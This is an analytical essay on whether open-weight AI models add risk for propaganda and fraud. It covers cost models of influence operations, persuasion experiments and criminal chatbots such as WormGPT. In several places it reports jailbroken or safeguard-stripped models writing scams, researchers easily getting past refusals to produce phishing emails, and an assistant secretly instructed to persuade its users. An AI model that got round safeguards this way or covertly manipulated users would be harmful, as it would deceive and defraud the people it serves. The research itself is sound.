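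The value of that independence depends on how much a provider can disrupt an operation. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates this for an operation that writes short social media posts. Without AI, each post costs the operation w/L, where w is a worker's hourly wage in dollars and L is the number of posts the worker writes in an hour. Musser took values for w and L from job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda outfits, which paid workers between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and expected 5 to 25 posts an hour.

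With AI, the workers review drafts instead of writing posts. If they review α times as fast as they write, each draft costs w/(αL) in wages, plus a small amount c to run the model. Only a fraction p of the drafts are usable, so a usable post costs

(w/(αL) + c) / p.

Running the model costs so little that AI saves money roughly whenever α is greater than 1/p. For example, someone who reviews drafts four times as fast as they write them saves money if more than one draft in four is usable. Musser's average break-even point was also one in four.

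The provider of a closed model can make this more expensive by looking for propaganda and banning accounts. If each draft has a probability d of leading to a ban, and each ban costs the operation B dollars, the cost of a usable post rises to

(w/(αL) + c + Bd) / p.

Musser assumed that a ban takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, about as long as it takes to set up a new account. With a self-hosted model, Bd is zero. The table applies the formulas to 10 million posts, using the middle of Musser's ranges: an hourly wage of $5.47, 15 posts an hour, reviewing six times as fast as writing, one cent per draft to run the model, and $6.84 per ban. In this example, 75% of the closed model's drafts are usable, compared with 70% of the open model's.

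| How the operation produces its posts | Cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|
| People write them all | $3.65 million |
| Closed model, no monitoring | $0.94 million |
| Closed model, 1 draft in 1,000 leads to a ban | $1.03 million |
| Closed model, 1 draft in 100 leads to a ban | $1.86 million |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | $1.01 million |

If no open model exists, the operation's only alternative to the closed model is to pay writers $3.65 million. Monitoring can then add up to $2.7 million to its costs before it abandons the closed model, which happens when about 3 drafts in 100 lead to a ban. If an open model is available, the operation switches to it when only about 1 draft in 1,350 leads to a ban, so monitoring can never add more than about $67,000, however good detection becomes.

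Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of values and got the same pattern. Perfect monitoring could impose average costs of up to about $3.5 million with no open model, but less than $250,000 with an open model that performed 90% as well. Musser also gives $740,000 for what appears to be the pair of models in the table, but that is much more than the formula allows.

The table leaves out the cost of setting up a self-hosted model. Musser's example is $600 for fine-tuning, which an operation would recover after about 130,000 posts if the alternative were an equally good closed model whose provider banned it once in every 1,000 drafts. If it instead trained a better model from scratch for $4.6 million, it would need about 410 million posts to recover the cost. Musser concluded that even governments have little financial reason to train a model just for propaganda. This raises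 the marginal risk of publishing weights, because a developer who does so gives propagandists something most would not have paid to build.

The inputs are rough, though. The wages come from a handful of reports about Russia, and the reviewing speed comes from studies of programmers. Musser also left out the cost of running fake accounts and finding an audience, which can exceed the cost of writing. And some operations copy articles, which is much cheaper than paying writers. DCWeekly did this, and so did the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank that OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) exposed. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet.

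### Why other operations still use ChatGPT

Several large operations have not moved to their own models, although on Musser's figures all of them should have by now. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), they hired local researchers who wrote much of what the centre published and apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to produce some forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings. But they mainly used it to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material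 with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real publications, using ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors.

Neither group has explained why it used a closed model, but they had little reason to avoid one for much of this work. Safeguards against propaganda would not obviously block a request to tidy up a report or a letter to an editor, so the operators did not need a model without them. The Iranian operation also produced so few articles that, even with many drafts of each, it was probably far below the 130,000 posts at which self-hosting pays off in Musser's example.

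Convenience probably matters too. Musser suggested that propagandists might choose the easiest option even when it costs more, and noted that Russian operations had made little use of faked video for years after the technology existed. A ChatGPT user needs no server or technical staff, and gets a better model than the small Llama that CopyCop probably runs.

Bans are also easy to get round. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the Russian operators connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes another Russian operation that returned to ChatGPT a year after the company exposed it and also used other companies' AI tools to make videos.

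Open weights add little for operations like these, because a closed model already does what they want. CopyCop gains more, since it publishes in bulk and wants to fine-tune models on Russian state news. But a shortage of text rarely limits an operation's reach, and an open-weight model can't supply followers. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes seven posts that an operator linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X. The one with the most views, over 150,000, came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the one with the fewest, 57, came from an account with 827.

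The operations' results are consistent with this. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a review of AI-assisted operations that included CopyCop, found that AI had increased their speed and scale but content quality had stayed low. Recorded Future routinely rated the impact of CopyCop's stories at 3 or 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, and occasionally at 5. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI gave the Russian operation in Latin America a 5, the highest rating for any operation it had disrupted. That operation relied on real employees and forged documents, and made only limited use of AI.

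### Which misuse comes to light

These cases are not a fair sample. OpenAI can read what people type into ChatGPT, and one suspicious account can lead its investigators to the rest of an operation. They found the International Burke Institute that way, starting from a few promotional posts. No company can monitor self-hosted models like this. CopyCop's models became known because the network published their stray replies, Dougan talked to journalists, and the US government investigated.

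OpenAI's February report says that in October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without it. Other reports that the user pasted in described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned of this activity because the user asked for help with editing, and could otherwise have missed it.

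The campaign continued despite the refusal, though OpenAI does not say which model, if any, replaced ChatGPT. The case does not prove that publishing the weights of DeepSeek and Qwen made a difference, since Chinese police could probably have obtained models from Chinese companies anyway. The campaign achieved little. OpenAI found videos with no more than four views, and the operators reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of their accounts within days.

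Counts of known incidents can therefore mislead about which models propagandists use. Suppose that 60 operations use closed models and 40 host their own (these figures are invented). If providers catch half of the 60, and investigators identify the model behind one in 20 of the self-hosted operations, the public record will contain 30 cases with closed models and 2 with self-hosted ones. Self-hosting would make up 6% of the recorded cases, though 40% of the operations used it. The true shares are unknown, so the small number of documented cases doesn't show whether self-hosted propaganda is rare or common but mostly undetected.

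The known self-hosted operations will also tend to be the careless ones, because an operation that checks its articles leaves no stray chatbot replies in the text for investigators to find. This is another reason to be wary of concluding from CopyCop that altered models work badly. OpenAI's reports have their own bias, because the company chooses which cases to publish and benefits from showing that its monitoring works.

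Social media platforms and web hosts are better placed to compare, since they can look for fake accounts and copied websites regardless of which model wrote the text. They usually cannot identify the model, though, so their figures can measure how much propaganda there is but not how much of it depends on open weights.

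## Experiments on how persuasive open models can be made

Readers of DCWeekly found its AI-written articles about as convincing as the ones it had copied from other sites. Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. Several teams have measured how much talking with a chatbot changes people's political opinions, and one tested whether a small model that anyone can download could be as persuasive as a leading closed one.

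*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), an early study of written propaganda, used technology based on GPT-3. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) lists it among the studies in which language models shifted people's attitudes. The paper adds that this research mostly tested older models and did not compare them with campaign advertisements, so it is now a historical baseline.

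### Size, instructions and further training

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reported three much larger experiments. They tested 19 models on 707 political statements with British adults recruited online. The reported total of 76,977 participants includes repeat visits by some of the 42,357 people who took part.

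Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, then rated the statement again. They had to exchange only two messages to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect, measured as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, was 9.4 points across all the versions tested.

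A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points, while a 200-word message by the same model moved it by 6.9. The team then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the original training | 1.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the participant | 0.4 |
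| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |
| Picking the most promising of 12 draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising of 12 or 20 draft replies, closed models | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |

The comparison of sizes depended on open weights, because companies train their chatbots in different, undisclosed ways that make it hard to isolate the effect of size. Hackenburg and colleagues took Qwen and Llama models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters and fine-tuned them all on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. The larger of these models were reliably more persuasive, but size made no clear difference among models that companies had fine-tuned in their own ways. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, at 11.8 points, was more persuasive than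 GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, although both are probably considerably larger.

### Bringing a small model level with a large one

The small open model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, about the size of the model CopyCop probably runs. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, which made no detectable difference. They then trained a second model on 56,283 further conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, Llama drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose which one to send.

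Selecting replies raised the small Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The largest Llama took some 50 times as much computing to train as the small one, and on the trend among the uniformly tuned models, that increase would also add about 3 points.

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concluded that fine-tuning can make even tiny models that anyone can obtain as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because fine-tuning Llama itself produced no measurable gain, and the model that chose Llama's replies was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service. A propagandist who copied the method exactly would depend on OpenAI, which could ban the account. An open-weight model might choose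 replies just as well, but the team did not try one.

The propagandist would also need the training conversations, each with ratings taken before and after it. The researchers published their code and summary data but withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy, so anyone repeating the work would have to pay for thousands of new ones. A government could afford that more easily than a small group. The small Llama had caught up with an older version of GPT-4o, but the newer version was still almost 3 points ahead.

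A more recent study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), also found an open model less persuasive than a closed one. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 and the closed Claude Sonnet 5 argued with people about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary) and Claude by 0.82. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the size of the gap is uncertain. DeepSeek achieved about two thirds of Claude's effect without special training in persuasion.

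These results suggest that open weights add little risk for ordinary political argument if closed models are part of the baseline. The four closed models in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues argued for the assigned position in every conversation, so a campaigner did not need open weights to avoid refusals. Choosing among draft replies doesn't require the weights either. Self-hosting would matter more to someone who expected a ban, or who wanted arguments that a closed model would refuse to make. The experiments used mainstream policy positions, so they don't show how persuasive those refused arguments would be.

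### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. One model extracted the claims and another, with access to web search, scored each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. On a sample, its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The team counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did.

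Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Selecting persuasive replies lowered the Llama models' accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Roughly 30% of the small Llama's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for GPT-4.5 in the same experiment.

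The team used the data to find the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average across all versions was 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

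The inaccuracy may be a side effect of making so many claims rather than what makes them persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama to invent information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Either way, a propagandist who only wants a persuasive chatbot is likely to get a good deal of misinformation with it.

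### What the 2026 experiments added

Chen and colleagues tested seven closed models on 19,145 Americans and compared some of them with campaign videos. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college tuition rose by 20 percentage points on average after conversations with the chatbots, and by 13.5 after a video. The conversations lasted several minutes and contained hundreds of words, while the video lasted no more than a minute, so the experiment compared two ways of campaigning rather than arguments of equal length.

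Another study gave models the same instructions to use facts and evidence but, unlike Hackenburg's team, found no overall benefit. The instructions helped some models slightly but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13. A propagandist would have to test a technique on the chosen model, since what works on one model may not work on another.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared closed models with human persuaders, including elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000, but the models' effect was 4.6 points larger. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, it did no better than debaters who had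 trained against it. The advantage seems to come from producing a lot of material quickly, which a self-hosted model can also do, though the experiments did not include an open model.

### From a paid survey to an election

The persuasive effects fade over time. In the 2025 experiments, people who had talked with GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of the change in their views after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months, and the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A chatbot that talks to voters in the last week of a campaign would therefore lose less of its effect by election day than one that talks to them months earlier.

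Voters also have firmer views on candidates than on many policies. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is less than half the average effect in the British experiments on policy, although the studies also differed in other ways.

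None of these experiments had a second chatbot arguing the opposite case to the same person. In an election both sides can use AI, so some of the effects would probably cancel out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues worry that the side with better access will win, or that developers will gain power by deciding which positions their models may defend. Open weights would reduce both dangers, though they would also make capable models available to foreign propagandists. Poorer campaigns could download such a model, and its developer could not stop them from using it to argue their side.

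Attention is the hardest condition to reproduce, because researchers pay people to have the persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by building a general-purpose assistant and paying 3,160 American voters to use it for whatever they liked. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

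The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. The campaign changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, while the conversation changed it by 21 points. The campaign had few opportunities to persuade people. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's assistant. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. Those who did usually got a few sentences, and the estimated effect on them was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users also rated the assistant as more biased and said they were less willing to recommend it.

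This experiment imitates a company that manipulates its own customers. A propagandist with a downloaded model has no customers, so reaching people is even harder. But the propagandist can start conversations on social media instead of waiting for someone to mention the economy.

### Whether content or reach is the bottleneck

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (December 2025) offers a reason for doubt, which is that a propagandist usually gains more from a larger audience than from a more persuasive message. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive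 messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

The evidence is consistent with that comparison. Among the posts that the Rybar operator generated from one prompt, the most viewed drew over 2,600 times as many views as the least viewed. In the British experiments, the most persuasive combinations were 1.7 times as effective as the average.

Suppose a propagandist offers a chatbot to a million people, and 1% of them (an invented figure) talk to it for long enough to feel its full effect. The unimproved small Llama, which shifts opinion by 6 points, would move average opinion across the million by 0.06 points. Selecting better replies would raise this to 0.09. Keeping the unimproved model but getting 2% of people to talk to it would raise it to 0.12, so on these figures doubling the audience moves average opinion more than everything the researchers did to improve Llama.

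One reply is that AI can also help with distribution. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a *New York Times* report, describes operations by Iran, China and groups in Israel that used agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, built on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Facebook, X, TikTok and Instagram and filled them with false posts. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this. The report gives better evidence that open weights help such campaigns than the persuasion experiments do, because the operators relied on being able to alter the models. But the campaigns were crude, and new accounts start with no followers.

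Senator Mark Warner warned that AI tools can also identify audiences for propagandists to target (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). Officials feared that propagandists would use such tactics in the midterm elections, though it was unclear in October whether anyone was doing so.

Propagandists can also spread false stories through closed AI products that people already use. In October 2026, a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Open weights would have contributed only if the propagandists had used them to make the video.

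Propaganda may also work without changing anyone's opinion. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, discuss a study of CopyCop's invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Researchers at Clemson University, who think Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about, followed the stories through social media and into Google searches. A survey that measures only whether people agree with a statement would miss that effect.

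## WormGPT, cloned voices and swapped faces in fraud

Unlike a propagandist, who needs a large audience, a fraudster can profit from a handful of victims. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, to refuse requests for scam emails and malicious software. In June 2023 a seller on Hack Forums, a website where people trade hacking tools, offered an alternative called WormGPT that would answer such requests. It cost €60 to €100 a month, or about €5,000 for a private installation, according to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025).

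WormGPT's sellers said that it ran on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters published by the research group EleutherAI in 2021. One of its makers, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service had used GPT-J since its launch, but would not discuss where its models came from. Cybersixgill, a company that monitors criminal forums, found a seller naming the same model that July. Outsiders had little chance to check. *Malla*, a survey of criminal chatbots by Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), reports that the team paid for WormGPT but never received access, and other buyers complained of the same thing. GPT-J is a plausible choice, because it was free and had not been trained to refuse requests, but the only evidence that WormGPT used it comes from people selling the product.

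The business was small. The programmer claimed about 200 customers, and Lin and colleagues traced payments of $28,325 to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses over roughly two months. The programmer told Krebs on Security that, apart from its large dataset, WormGPT was no different from any other uncensored model or a jailbroken ChatGPT. If so, publishing GPT-J gave these customers little they could not have found elsewhere.

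After press attention, WormGPT's makers barred requests about financial crime, though some requests for scam emails still worked. They closed the service on 8 August 2023, the day Krebs on Security published the programmer's name. GPT-J remained available to anyone who wanted to build a replacement.

### Successors on open and closed models

Other sellers have since used the WormGPT name for their own chatbots. Researchers have identified the models behind several of these and some similar services.

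| Service | On sale in | Model behind it | Weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | 2023 | GPT-J | Open | Sellers' statements |
| WolfGPT and Evil-GPT | 2023 | Older OpenAI models | Closed | The services' source code |
| FreedomGPT | 2023 | A version of Llama 2 | Open | Its published code; analysis of its answers |
| A second WormGPT | 2024 | Mixtral | Open | Its hidden instructions and its answers |
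| A third WormGPT | 2025 | Grok | Closed | Its hidden instructions and its answers |
| Kriminal | 2026 | Mainly Grok | Closed | Its website's code and its answers |

CyberScoop says such chatbots are usually assembled from open-source models, but only half of those in the table are. The attributions of the two later WormGPTs are among the weaker ones, because a chatbot can be wrong about which model it runs on. The evidence that Kriminal runs on Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is stronger. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that the security company ThreatDown found Grok named in the website's code, and the chatbot also named Grok when asked. The code also named Anthropic's Claude, but nothing else confirmed that Kriminal used it.

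Two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, also appear in Kriminal's code. Its operators rented even these models, through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to models running on other firms' computers. This spared them the cost of servers but left them dependent on a company that could cut them off.

Kriminal's advertising denied that it was a jailbreak of somebody else's model. Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality* warned that some criminal chatbots might be just jailbroken versions of ChatGPT, sold to scam buyers. Sellers have a reason to claim a model of their own, since customers could try a jailbreak themselves, so their advertisements probably make criminals' use of open weights look more common than it is.

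The market for malicious AI models has continued despite its scams. Techzine's *Malicious LLMs lower the threshold for cybercrime* reports that a WormGPT 4 was on sale from $50 a month. In August 2026 the security company Trellix described a service called MessiahGPT, which promised phishing kits and ransomware, according to Ticong (2026) in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*. A month later Sophos, another security company, found Luciferus, which Markovic (2026) describes as a subscription in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*.

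### How many of the services used open models

*Malla* has the best count of open and closed models behind criminal chatbots. Lin and colleagues searched nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. They found 14 services, obtained nine and identified the model behind seven. For four of the seven, they found the model's name in the source code, network traffic or hosting page. For the other three, they trained a program to recognise which model had written an answer, and its results matched the clues they already had. Six of the seven ran on OpenAI's models, and FreedomGPT ran on an open one.

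They also found 198 free chatbots that would produce malicious code, scam emails or fake websites. People had built these on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where anyone can make a chatbot from a choice of models. Only two of the 198 used an open model, and 174 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. These counts partly reflect which models the sites offered and how freely people could use them, so they are weaker evidence of what criminals would choose.

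WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT used older closed models from OpenAI that wrote harmful material without a jailbreak. OpenAI retired those models on 4 January 2024, and all three services stopped working. FreedomGPT, which used Llama 2, was still running in March, when Lin and colleagues last checked, and no company could have stopped it by retiring that model. But three services that relied on jailbreaking closed models also survived, so relying on a closed model did not always make a service short-lived.

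The *Malla* figures come from seven services in 2023, when open models were much weaker than today's. More recent counts are larger but measure something different. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed, and 8,164 repackaged copies. It also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classed 411 as explicitly malicious, a category that covers hacking tools as well as fraud. An AI model did the classifying, and nobody measured how often it was wrong.

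Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, including some that had never had safeguards. On three underground forums they found only 32 listings related to such models, mostly about erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Both counts start from open models, so they can't measure what share of criminal chatbots use one, but they show that a fraudster can easily find a model without safeguards.

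Lin and colleagues also tested whether the services in *Malla* wrote convincing scams. They showed 83 American adults a mixture of genuine and fraudulent emails without the senders' addresses. Participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' emails as fraudulent, compared with 69% of ordinary fraudulent emails from before ChatGPT, so a criminal in 2023 could do better by copying an old email than by paying for one of these services. Participants also wrongly suspected more than a third of the genuine emails. The chatbots' emails tended to demand account details urgently, which made people suspicious, while many of the older scams only invited a reply.

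### Phishing experiments

Phishing means posing as someone trustworthy, usually by email, to get people to open a harmful link or hand over money or passwords. Fred Heiding and colleagues have tested phishing on volunteers three times, using newer AI models each time.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 112 people received one of four types of email. Between 19% and 28% of recipients clicked the link in a generic phishing email, compared with 30% to 44% for emails written by OpenAI's GPT and 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using an established set of rules.

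A year later the gap had closed. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, for a $5 gift card or donation. They expected targeted marketing emails but did not know the researchers would record their clicks. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

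| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Personalised, written and sent by AI | 54% |
| The same, with a person able to make corrections | 56% |

The AI emails and the experts' email both did 4.5 times as well as the control, so that difference mostly reflects how well the emails suited the recipients. With such small groups, the margin of error on each 54% is about 20 percentage points either way, so the AI could have been noticeably better or worse than the experts without the experiment detecting it. The researchers counted clicks, and many people who click a link would stop before entering a password or sending money.

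The experiment showed more clearly how much work AI saves. A personalised AI email cost about 4 cents, while researching a person and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes. For 10,000 people, that is $400 compared with more than 5,600 hours of work. The experts in the experiment had avoided this work by sending their whole group the same email about a research project, a topic that suited students and academics. Heiding and colleagues doubted that this would work on a larger and more varied group. They estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences.

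These results came from closed models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails, and GPT-4o researched the recipients. The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 but didn't send its emails to participants. Most models refused explicit requests for phishing emails, but the researchers easily got past the refusals. A good phishing email can be identical to a genuine one, so a model that refused to write anything a fraudster might use would also refuse a lot of ordinary business correspondence. A model without safeguards therefore offers less of an advantage for phishing than for plainly harmful tasks.

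Access to the weights could still help fraudsters. Heiding and colleagues noted that a fraudster could fine-tune a model for phishing, but did not test whether this made emails more effective. Self-hosting would also protect fraudsters from being banned by a model's provider. OpenAI has reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks that used its models.

In the same experiment, Claude flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails when asked how suspicious they were, and none of 18 genuine ones. Eighteen genuine emails are too few to show that Claude would be usable as an office email filter, because a filter that wrongly flagged one genuine email in 20 would still have a 40% chance of flagging none of the 18.

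### The test with older volunteers

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails over a few days, and 12 (11%) clicked on at least one link. Two of the five model families in the study have public weights.

| Developer's model | Weights | Emails sent | Clicks |
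|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Open | 91 | 8 |
| xAI's Grok | Closed | 83 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 40 | 0 |
| OpenAI's GPT | Closed | 33 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude | Closed | 22 | 1 |

Volunteers clicked on 6% of the open models' emails and 3% of the closed models' emails, but 12 clicks are too few to rank the models. Among the open models, only Meta's got any clicks, and the emails differed in subject as well as in the model that wrote them. The experiment also had no control group, so it can't show whether ordinary scam emails would have done as well. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful than usual.

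The accompanying refusal test is more informative about openness. Heiding and Lermen sent 40 requests for scam messages to each of six models through the developers' programming interfaces. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four each complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one of the four categories of request. Of these, Llama 4 and DeepSeek have open weights, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are closed. A fraudster refused by one closed model could therefore have used another.

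Reuters journalists who worked with Heiding and Lermen documented how gangs abducted people, held them in "scam factories" in Southeast Asia and forced them to use language models to defraud strangers. A chatbot helps these gangs write in languages their workers don't speak and keep up a conversation for weeks, which a test with a single phishing email does not measure.

Heiding and Lermen want the law to require AI companies to watch for fraud and disrupt it. Such a law would not reach self-hosted models, but their other proposals don't depend on which model a fraudster uses. They suggest a system that lets recipients verify who sent a message, and identity checks for people who buy website addresses.

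### The Arup theft

In early 2024 criminals stole about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million) from the British engineering company Arup. An employee in Hong Kong received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer and suspected fraud. The employee then made 15 transfers after joining a video call in which every other participant was a fake that looked and sounded like the officer or one of several colleagues.

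Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had prepared the call in advance from online recordings of the staff. Neither the police nor Arup has publicly named the software, which could have been free, commercial or a mix of both. The case is therefore not evidence for or against publishing weights, though people often cite it as a warning about deepfakes. The criminals probably did not need free software, since a gang that hoped to steal millions could have paid for commercial tools, and criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice in the telephone fraud that Shevlane and Dafoe cited in 2020.

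### Recognising and making cloned voices

Few people can reliably recognise a cloned voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played real and cloned voices to listeners. Listeners judged a clone and the real person to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing.

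A telephone fraud could be harder or easier to detect than the fakes in this test. The listeners knew that some voices might be fake, but someone whose relative seems to be calling in distress has no such warning. On the other hand, a caller has to answer questions, and the victim can hang up and ring the relative's usual number, which works however good the clone is.

The clones in the experiment came from ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning as a closed service. Ordinary fraudsters have been able to use such services for years. Barrington, Barua and colleagues (2023), in *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection*, noted that cheap commercial services made it easy to clone a voice, and mentioned reports that clones could fool banks that identify customers by voice.

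A closed voice-cloning service can ask for proof of the speaker's consent, but many have not. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning products in 2025. Four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical safeguard to confirm the speaker's consent and relied on little more than the customer's assurance. While such services are available, publishing a voice model of similar quality adds little marginal risk.

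The provider can still act after someone misuses its model. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Analysts traced the clone to ElevenLabs, which suspended the user responsible and could also have tightened its checks for all other users.

Nobody has this power over face-swapping software, which has been free to download since 2018, or over open-weight voice models. If the commercial services tightened their checks, some fraudsters would probably switch to those models, much as Musser's propagandists switch when bans become too expensive. Stricter checks would still stop fraudsters who lack the skill or patience to run a model themselves.

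### Counting models made to imitate real people

Misuse is easier to measure when models are published openly. Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for models fine-tuned to depict a particular real person. They found almost 35,000 that anyone could download, mostly on Civitai. Of these, 96% depicted women, and many had descriptions indicating that they were for making intimate images without consent. The models broke the sites' own rules.

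The researchers could make this count without the companies' help because the model files and their descriptions were public. Outsiders cannot count how many voices a closed service's customers have cloned without permission. Only the company has those records, and it may not know who consented.

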